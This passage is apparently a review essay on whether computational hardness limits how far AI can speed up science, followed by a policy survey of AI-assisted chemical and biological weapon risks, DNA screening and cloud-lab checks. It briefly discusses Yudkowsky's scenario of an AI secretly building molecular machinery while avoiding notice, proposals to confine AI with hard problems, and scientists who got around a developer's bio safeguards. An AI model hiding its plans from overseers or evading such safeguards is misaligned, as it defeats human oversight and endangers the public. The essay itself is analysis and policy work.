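| Most problems an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard | The proofs concern exact, general solutions in the worst case | Favours Gwern for ordinary molecules and natural proteins, but less so for strongly correlated systems |
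| Anyone can solve hard problems only when they are small | An approximate answer is often enough | Favours Gwern, since some learned potentials can handle 100,000 atoms |
| The best solver can handle only slightly larger problems than the others | Better software and more computers can make a big difference | Favours Gwern, since learned potentials are at least 1,000 times faster than DFT |
| Solving a slightly larger problem is only slightly more useful | A small advantage can win a race or a market | Mixed, because later stages limit the benefit of a faster search |
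| Small gains have small long-term effects | Small gains compound | Little evidence so far |

Gwern's replies to the first three premises are convincing. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, yet people have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities and a route within 0.05% of the shortest for 1.9 million. Gwern adds that people can often change the problem instead of solving it. Protein designers do this when they discard every sequence whose shape a model can't confidently predict.

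The reply to the fourth premise is less convincing for science, because Gwern's examples are mostly competitions. A chess program that is expected to score 94% against the world's best player would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. But a company that finds a drug candidate slightly sooner still has years of trials ahead. Small advantages do multiply if they apply at every stage. In the last section's trial figures, cutting failures by a fifth in each phase halved the spending per success.

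Gwern concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what an AI could do. Anyone who wants to establish a limit would have to work out how computing power and data affect performance on real tasks, and how that performance affects the world. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to people who forecast rapid progress.

### AlphaFold as a counterexample

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, treats protein folding as a supposed barrier that AI overcame. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without "planet-sized supercomputers", and says this objection has been less common since AlphaFold 2.

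AlphaFold showed that AI can solve the cases we care about even when a problem is hard in general, so critics were wrong to infer that it couldn't. Anyone who makes the same argument about another scientific problem now needs a reason to think its typical cases are hard too.

However, AlphaFold depended on large archives of measured structures and natural sequences, so it is poor evidence that an AI could predict things for which nobody has collected such data. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires more than predicting natural folds, because his AI designs new proteins that assemble into microscopic machinery. Protein design has improved greatly since 2022, but designers still make dozens of candidates and test them to see which ones work.

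### Where calculation runs out

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky with an argument that doesn't depend on NP-hardness:

1. Any AI has limited computing time, so it has to use approximations.
2. For some properties, even the best affordable approximation isn't accurate enough.
3. The AI will often lack information about the particular object it is dealing with, and more computing can't supply it.
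4. A complicated plan therefore needs experiments, which take time, allow mistakes and may be noticed.

The band gap is titotal's example of the second premise. No method at the time could guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary new material, and today's learned functionals still have far larger errors. An example of the third premise is a password that is the name of someone's first cat. If nobody wrote the name down, a better model of the owner's mind won't reveal it.

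titotal put the chance that at least one step of Yudkowsky's scenario is out of practical reach at above 99%. A step counted as within reach if an AI could do it in the first few tries with almost no experiments. Such a precise-sounding figure isn't justified, since titotal was guessing about several of the steps and said so.

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory places no practical limit on AI, because an AI needs to solve only the particular case in front of it and may find a way to avoid the problem altogether. A commenter on the post adds that an AI could run further trials if necessary, but would require "many fewer such attempts than a human would need".

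Titotal's main point, that experiments are necessary, still holds after this reply, and the remaining question is how many are needed. Published comparisons suggest that autonomous laboratories typically need about a sixth as many experiments, though mostly compared with random choice, and the reduction is smaller compared with experts. More capable AI may reduce the number further, but current calculations still miss a lot, since only 8 of 34 predicted compounds formed when tested. The time experiments take and the mistakes also affect ordinary research, though being noticed matters only to an AI with something to hide.

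### titotal's claims about machine learning

titotal also made predictions about machine learning, and they have a mixed record. In 2023 titotal expected it mainly to speed up DFT calculations without making them more accurate, but allowed that someone might learn a better exchange-correlation functional. Microsoft's Skala has since done this for ordinary molecules.

In a later, more doubtful essay, *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, titotal notes that DeepMind's learned functional, DM21, gave no answer for about 30% of the materials in one test. A colleague of titotal's thought this problem was built into the approach, because a neural network makes the energy landscape jagged and a program can't reliably find the lowest point. Skala's results count against that view, since only about 1.1% of its calculations failed to converge at the first attempt, although the test molecules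 were different. The colleague preferred to let machine learning adjust a few parameters of an established functional. Skala goes further than this, though it builds on an old formula.

titotal was right about learned potentials. At a conference of about 250 specialists in electronic structure methods, roughly a quarter of the talks and posters were about machine learning. Three senior professors on a panel all named learned potentials as a promising use. Other chemists have gone further. Chemistry World's *Some researchers are declaring the death of DFT* reports that the theoretical chemist Markus Reiher announced DFT's death at a conference after Meta released its large dataset and models. That is an exaggeration, since DFT supplied the models' training data and chemists still need it for properties such as band gaps. But for many routine energies and forces, Reiher's claim is close to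 the truth.

The essay's claims about language models are now its most outdated. Speakers at the conference mentioned language models only in two passing jokes, and titotal doubted that AI agents would add much, because free software for automating such calculations had existed since 2020. Language models have since planned 36,000 laboratory reactions and run whole searches for new crystals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that in 2025 AI began to replace entire scientific workflows, not just single steps, but that the best agents scored below 20% on tests of replicating whole papers. Those scores come from older models, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

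The essay also predicts that if simulations suddenly became 100 times faster, researchers would rush through the newly easy problems, then move on to harder ones until they had used up their computing time again. This seems right, so a large speedup can leave researchers as busy as before, but with all the easier problems solved.

### Adams restates the case from hardness

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, returned to complexity theory in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed. He argues that claims about what a superintelligence could do can't be tested because "intelligence" has no technical definition. "Hardness" does have one, and it applies to every computer program. Since hard problems are common in practice, Adams expects them to limit any AI, just as they limit people.

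Adams is right that no AI is exempt from mathematics. His argument is weak where he infers from a problem being hard that the difficulty is common in practice. His first example of a hard problem is the route-finding problem Gwern used, which people routinely solve well enough to plan deliveries. We also can't infer from the proofs how an AI would compare with human scientists. If both face the same limits, the AI could still be a thousand times faster within them.

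He also proposes using hard problems to confine AI systems, as cryptographers use them to keep people from reading secret messages. Cryptographers choose problems that seem hard on typical inputs, so this is a better use of the idea than applying it to problems that occur in nature. But they usually rely on unproved assumptions. Adams wrote that serious people mostly don't worry about AI breaking cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that there was no immediate threat to the public. The announcement doesn't show that NP-hard problems are easy, but it is a reason not to treat a problem as a safe barrier just because people have failed to solve it.

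### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

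Amodei observes that a few discoveries, about one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system CRISPR comes from, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Amodei takes such delays, and the fact that the same few people often make these discoveries, as signs that a shortage of talent limits how often they happen. If so, he argues, AI could make them at least ten times as often.

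Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because cells take time to grow, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to repeat experiments to learn things they can't deduce. He and titotal agree that experiments limit how fast science can advance, but Amodei expects a much higher limit than titotal does, because many experiments can run side by side.

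CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that more thought might have produced sooner, but it is hand-picked, and we don't know how many equally important discoveries depended on new data. In the economist Benjamin Jones's model, with his middle estimate for bottlenecks, an infinitely capable AI would have to take over roughly half of researchers' current tasks to produce a tenfold speedup. Amodei assumes that powerful AI would do nearly all of them, so his forecast is consistent with the model, though it doesn't follow from today's surrogates.

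Clinical trials are the hardest part of the forecast to defend. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need many patients to detect the benefit. As a rule of thumb, doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. He points out that covid vaccines won approval in nine months, and thinks about a year per drug is possible. Better drugs would make trials smaller but not always much shorter, particularly when a disease develops slowly or a side effect takes years to appear.

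Amodei has since put more weight on regulators. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which he expects AI to surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if the trend continues. In mid-2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that a large influx of AI-designed candidates would overload it. He wants regulators to prepare to accept simulations in place of some animal tests, dose comparisons and control groups. The speed of his compressed century therefore depends partly on whether such simulations are accurate and regulators trust them, and there is still little evidence that AI can predict trial results.

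### Slower and faster forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development and adoption of useful products. A new method can spread online in a day, but organizations have to learn how to use it, and where mistakes are dangerous, they have to test it in the real world. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it.

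AlphaFold gives this view some support. Scientists adopted it quickly and basic research grew, but there was no matching rise in early drug experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for steps done entirely on a computer. A chemist who already runs simulations can replace DFT with a learned potential in an afternoon.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a much faster route in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Then robots build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. If this happened, research would no longer be short of laboratories or people to run them.

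More laboratories would not make each experiment shorter, though. Suppose a battery project needs ten rounds of tests, each lasting a month, and the results of each round determine what to test next. A thousand extra robots could test a thousand more batteries in every round, but ten rounds would still take ten months. The robots would shorten the project only if researchers learned enough from the larger rounds to skip some of the later ones. The final stage of Forethought's scenario also assumes a technology that doesn't exist and would itself take many experiments to develop.

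The US government's target is more modest than Amodei's forecast but still ambitious. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robots through a shared AI platform. The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which requires about 7% growth a year. In Jones's model, even infinitely productive machines would speed up research by only 2.25 times if people kept all their current tasks. The programme will probably miss its target unless AI takes over a good part of the researchers' work.

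Experts are also divided. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts on average gave about a one-in-four chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI shortens years of research to days or weeks. They gave a slightly higher chance to a slow scenario in which AI is merely a useful assistant. Years of work might well shrink to days for a mathematician, but probably not for a chemist who has to age a battery for a year.

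### Better exact algorithms

The forecasts so far rely mainly on AI that predicts results, plans research or directs robots. AI can also speed up calculations without approximation by finding better algorithms. In late 2026 it did this for matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third and is one of the most common operations in scientific computing.

The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Over several decades, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it could eventually reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and released an AI-generated proof in November that no method can do better.

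The result matters for chemistry because the N³ growth of standard DFT comes from operations on large matrices, which in theory can run about as fast as matrix multiplication. With an exponent of 3, a system ten times larger takes 1,000 times as long. With 2.37 it would take about 234 times as long, and with 2.25 about 178 times. Most of the theoretical gain was therefore available before 2026, yet standard DFT programs still scale roughly as N³.

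A lower exponent doesn't guarantee a faster calculation, because running time also depends on a constant factor. Suppose that for a table with n rows, a new method needs 1,000 × n^2.25 operations and the school method needs n³. The new method would be faster only for tables with more than 10,000 rows. If the factor were a million, the tables would need more than 100 million rows, and storing one would take about 80 petabytes. Earlier record-breaking methods had such large factors that nobody used them for real calculations. Chemists will benefit from the new exponent only if someone finds a version of the method with a small factor.

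The lower limit applies to methods that work for every pair of tables. In a large insulating crystal, most of the entries are close to zero, and chemists already use programs that skip them. These programs can beat n^2.25 without contradicting the proof. Like the hardness theorems, this limit on the general problem can still allow large improvements in the cases people need.

The result supports both sides of the older argument. Naam and Adams were right that some problems require a minimum amount of computation that no intelligence can reduce. But most experts had guessed wrong about that minimum for matrix multiplication until AI found it. Forecasters should therefore be careful about assuming that today's methods in chemistry are close to the best possible.

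### Measuring the disagreements

Many of these forecasts are hard to check because they don't define "progress". More careful tracking is possible. In *Looking back and to the future*, Hocky and White (2025) graded their own four-year-old predictions about language models in chemistry. The table lists measurable quantities that would distinguish the faster forecasts from the slower ones.

| Quantity | Faster forecasts | Slower forecasts | How to measure it |
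|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of experiments that have to follow one another | A few | Many | Give AI-guided teams and expert teams the same problem and equipment, then count the rounds |
| Time per round | Falls, as quick tests replace slow ones | Stays much the same | Record when every experiment in a project starts and ends |
| Share of tests that a prediction can replace | Large enough to shorten trials | Small outside familiar cases | Publish predictions before the tests and compare them with the results |
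| Share of researchers' tasks that AI can take over | Well over half | Much less, for many years | Have AI systems and people carry out the same complete projects, and let judges grade them blind |
| Time from first idea to finished product | Falls several-fold | Falls slightly | Give some randomly chosen teams the AI tools first, then follow all the teams |

The first quantity is the most relevant to the disagreement between titotal and Amodei, and a laboratory could measure it within months. Existing acceleration factors don't provide it, because they are based on the number of experiments rather than the number of rounds. A search that runs three rounds of 1,000 simultaneous tests may finish long before one that tests 50 samples one after another, even though it tests 60 times as many samples.

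The third quantity needs more care, because a company could publish only the predictions it is sure about. Researchers would have to choose the test cases in advance and include compounds or diseases unlike those in the training data. They would also have to count false alarms, because a model that predicts failure for every drug would be right about most of them but would reject every drug that works.

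The last quantity matters most to patients and manufacturers, but it takes the longest to measure. If a drug company randomly assigned AI tools to half of its new projects in 2027, the first of those drugs might not reach the market until the mid-2030s. By then, the study would be measuring the effect of tools that were many generations out of date.

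## What follows for forecasts of misuse?

The tools that help scientists design medicines could also help someone design a biological or chemical weapon. Officials and experts who have assessed the risk mostly agree that AI makes design easier, but that someone still has to make and test whatever the software proposes. They disagree about how long that will remain a serious obstacle, and about whether AI helps beginners or experts more. The hardness proofs are no reason for reassurance, because they concern the hardest inputs, and someone designing a weapon, like a company designing a drug, would need only one design that works.

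### Easier design, no need for approval

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argue that capabilities once limited to state programmes are becoming available to many more people. They attribute this to AI that supplies biological knowledge, AI that helps with design, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. These developments make innovation easier and, in their view, misuse too.

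The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, had 15 experts study AI during 2025. They reach a similar conclusion for chemistry in their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Planning how to make a molecule used to depend heavily on experience, but software can now do part of that work. The experts warn that misusing these tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals.

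A wrongdoer doesn't need regulatory approval or a commercial product, so forecasters can't assume that misuse will be slow just because years of trials slow new drugs. But a wrongdoer can skip only the stages that exist to protect patients and satisfy customers, and must still make something and find out whether it behaves as predicted.

In a widely cited 2022 study, a commercial drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. This is good evidence that people can turn a tool built for medicine to harmful ends, but making a weapon takes much more than a list of predictions.

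### Production, skill and testing

The US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), conclude that AI tools for biology help most with generating ideas and designs. The tools also help researchers learn from results, but do not necessarily make designs easier to produce physically. The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), points out that AI-generated designs may not be viable, and that researchers have to make and evaluate them to find out.

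The OPCW experts say the traditional obstacles to making chemical weapons are hands-on experience, access to ingredients, specialized equipment and supply chains. Better design software directly replaces only some of the hands-on experience. Legitimate research also suggests that predicted substances are often hard to make, since most of the 34 predicted crystals in the test described earlier failed to form. Experiments can also be noticed, as titotal argued.

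These obstacles could shrink. The National Academies expect that better automated laboratories may ease production and testing. General-purpose models can also help people with practical problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. That undermines the idea that practical knowledge comes only from experience. But giving good advice about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so we can't infer from this result how well a beginner would do with the model's help.

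Researchers have tried to measure this help directly by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Because of legal and safety constraints, they usually use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used models that are now outdated. A more recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. These studies mainly concern chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little research on how much a chat interface helps people use specialized design tools.

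The production argument is also stronger for beginners than for state weapons programmes. A beginner lacks a laboratory and the skill to use it, as well as a design, whereas a state programme already has laboratories and trained staff, so it might gain more from better designs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes.

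Forecasts of misuse depend on whether AI helps beginners or experts more, and specialists still disagree about that. If beginners gain most, more people become capable of an attack, whereas if experts gain most, the number of capable people stays small but each of them can do more.

### What assessments conclude about design tools

A chatbot mostly explains existing knowledge in ordinary language, while a specialized design tool learns from biological or chemical data and proposes new molecules or sequences. The National Academies focused on the design tools and assessed three possible harmful uses.

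| Possible use | What the tools could do in 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Designing simple biological molecules, such as toxins | Already capable | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Might model a few specific features | Too little data, and very complicated biology |
| Designing a new virus | Not capable | No known dataset to train on |

The main reason for the judgements in the last two rows is a lack of training data. The National Academies found no dataset for designing viruses that compares with the archive used to train AlphaFold. They therefore treat new datasets as the earliest warning of new capabilities. They recommend an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies decide in advance which datasets or capabilities should trigger a new risk assessment.

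This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because nobody has to predict when a capability will arrive. It is also a response to the "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of these tools, which the National Academies acknowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published about a year later, describes a model that generated a significantly modified virus from scratch. The result weakens the unqualified "not capable" in the table's last row, although it doesn't show that AI can design something capable of causing an epidemic, because the virus infects bacteria, not people. The National Academies give a model that could reliably generate new working viruses as one example of a reason to reassess the risk.

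The two reports also differ on existing pathogens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents, whereas the National Academies report says only that tools might model some relevant features. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a model can generate a design without anyone knowing whether it would work.

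Many of these tools are easy to obtain. One survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both risky and open. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. None of these figures measures how often people have tried to misuse the tools.

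The report describes "substantial uncertainty" about the overall risk. It cites more evidence than the January 2025 edition that AI gives more help than the internet alone, but recommends larger studies to confirm this. It also describes AI agents that can now operate specialized tools and laboratory equipment for a user. The distinction between chatbots and design tools has therefore become less useful, because someone who can't run a design tool may be able to ask an agent to do it. Researchers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones.

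The OPCW's concern has grown more gradually. Its scientific advisers noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, gave AI its own section in a 2018 report, and urged close monitoring of AI-assisted chemistry in 2023. The 2026 report is cautious about the present because automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research settings, but the experts expect them to spread. They also concluded that no single assessment can stay adequate for long at the current pace of change.

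### Developers' verdicts

AI companies publish their own risk assessments, mostly of general-purpose models. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it could do the work of the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

In 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second, the same overall verdict it had given the previous version, Mythos 5. But its position on known weapons has become firmer since 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4 that year, it added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though tests hadn't shown that it had.

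Anthropic treats scarce expertise as the main limit on new weapons, while the National Academies put more emphasis on missing data and physical production. If Anthropic is right, a model that could replace the experts would remove a major obstacle even without better laboratories, but if the National Academies are right, missing data and the difficulty of production would remain obstacles.

Outsiders struggle to check such verdicts because developers often withhold details that could help an attacker. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, recommends that Anthropic develop new tests for the second threshold with third parties, run more tests with human participants, and conduct independent risk assessments. According to the review, the newest automated test for that threshold dated from May 2026. These recommendations are reasonable, since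 a developer has a commercial interest in finding that it can release its model.

The standards are also changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may not mean quite the same thing from one edition to another.

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for some contractor chats. The gap lasted 11 months, and the company downgraded a verdict it had given in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The chats did not involve the general public, but the case shows that a company can believe a safeguard is in place when part of its system lacks it.

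### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to turn a biological design into a physical sample will often order synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whether or not the customer used AI, and the National Academies call it an important checkpoint because it applies when a design becomes physical.

A 2025 study found that screening software could miss some AI-redesigned proteins, and the software's makers then repaired it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) confirmed that four repaired programs were effective but called for additional approaches.

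For years, companies screened DNA orders mainly on a voluntary basis. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen orders with government-verified software, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal grants and other federal funding for up to five years.

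The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, which is a serious gap because someone planning harm has no reason to apply for a federal grant. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to everyone. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers ask for the same in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

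Foreign suppliers are another potential gap in screening. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own screening measures. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to follow them to sell in the United States. The rules would have to cover enough of the American market to make compliance worthwhile.

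American policy mostly controls the physical step. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy puts the duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design software. A separate policy from July 2026 restricts some dangerous laboratory research, including work based on computer-generated designs, but generally leaves purely computational research alone. This approach makes sense if production is the main obstacle, but it protects less against a group that can produce what it needs without outside suppliers.

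### Hazardous data and access to models

Developers can leave data about dangerous pathogens out of a model's training, which should make the model worse at the most dangerous tasks. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many such safeguards have not been thoroughly tested, and that users can remove some of them from models whose weights are public.

Leaving data out can also slow the development of vaccines and treatments, because researchers need to understand infectious diseases to develop them. The National Academies recommend collecting and publishing more biological data for AI, and suggest weighing the benefits of such research against possible misuse. Deciding which data are too dangerous to share will be difficult, since the same measurements may help people develop treatments or cause harm.

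Controlled access keeps a model's abilities intact but limits who can use them. Google DeepMind restricts its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organizations. For its widely available model Fable 5, Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions, reasoning that harmful requests can look like ordinary research. This probably prevented some misuse but also turned away biologists with legitimate questions.

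In a September 2026 case, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The Congressional Research Service adds that they were working scientists who had got around the company's safeguards, and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. The company could see the scientists' requests but could not reliably tell why they made them. Developers of freely downloadable tools usually can't see users' requests at all.

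### Customer checks at automated laboratories

Customers of "cloud laboratories" send instructions over the internet, and the provider's robots do the experiments. The OPCW report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organizations offering such services. A customer may never handle the materials or buy the equipment, so authorities who watch only for suspicious purchases could miss some of these experiments.

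Cloud laboratory providers can guard against misuse by checking each customer's identity, employer and stated purpose, controlling who can submit experiments, looking for suspicious requests, and keeping a digital record of every job. A cloud laboratory that does this may be easier to monitor than a private one, because the provider sees the work as well as the customer. This benefit disappears if the provider doesn't check its customers.

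There is still little evidence that these checks work. The OPCW experts draw mostly on policy proposals and reviews, not on trials that measured how many dangerous requests a provider caught or how many legitimate ones it refused. According to one review they cite, the security problems of autonomous laboratories are manageable if people remain clearly accountable and the systems are well protected against intruders. The experts recommend that the OPCW test realistic cases, work with the companies that build these laboratories, and develop a shared list of warning signs for governments.
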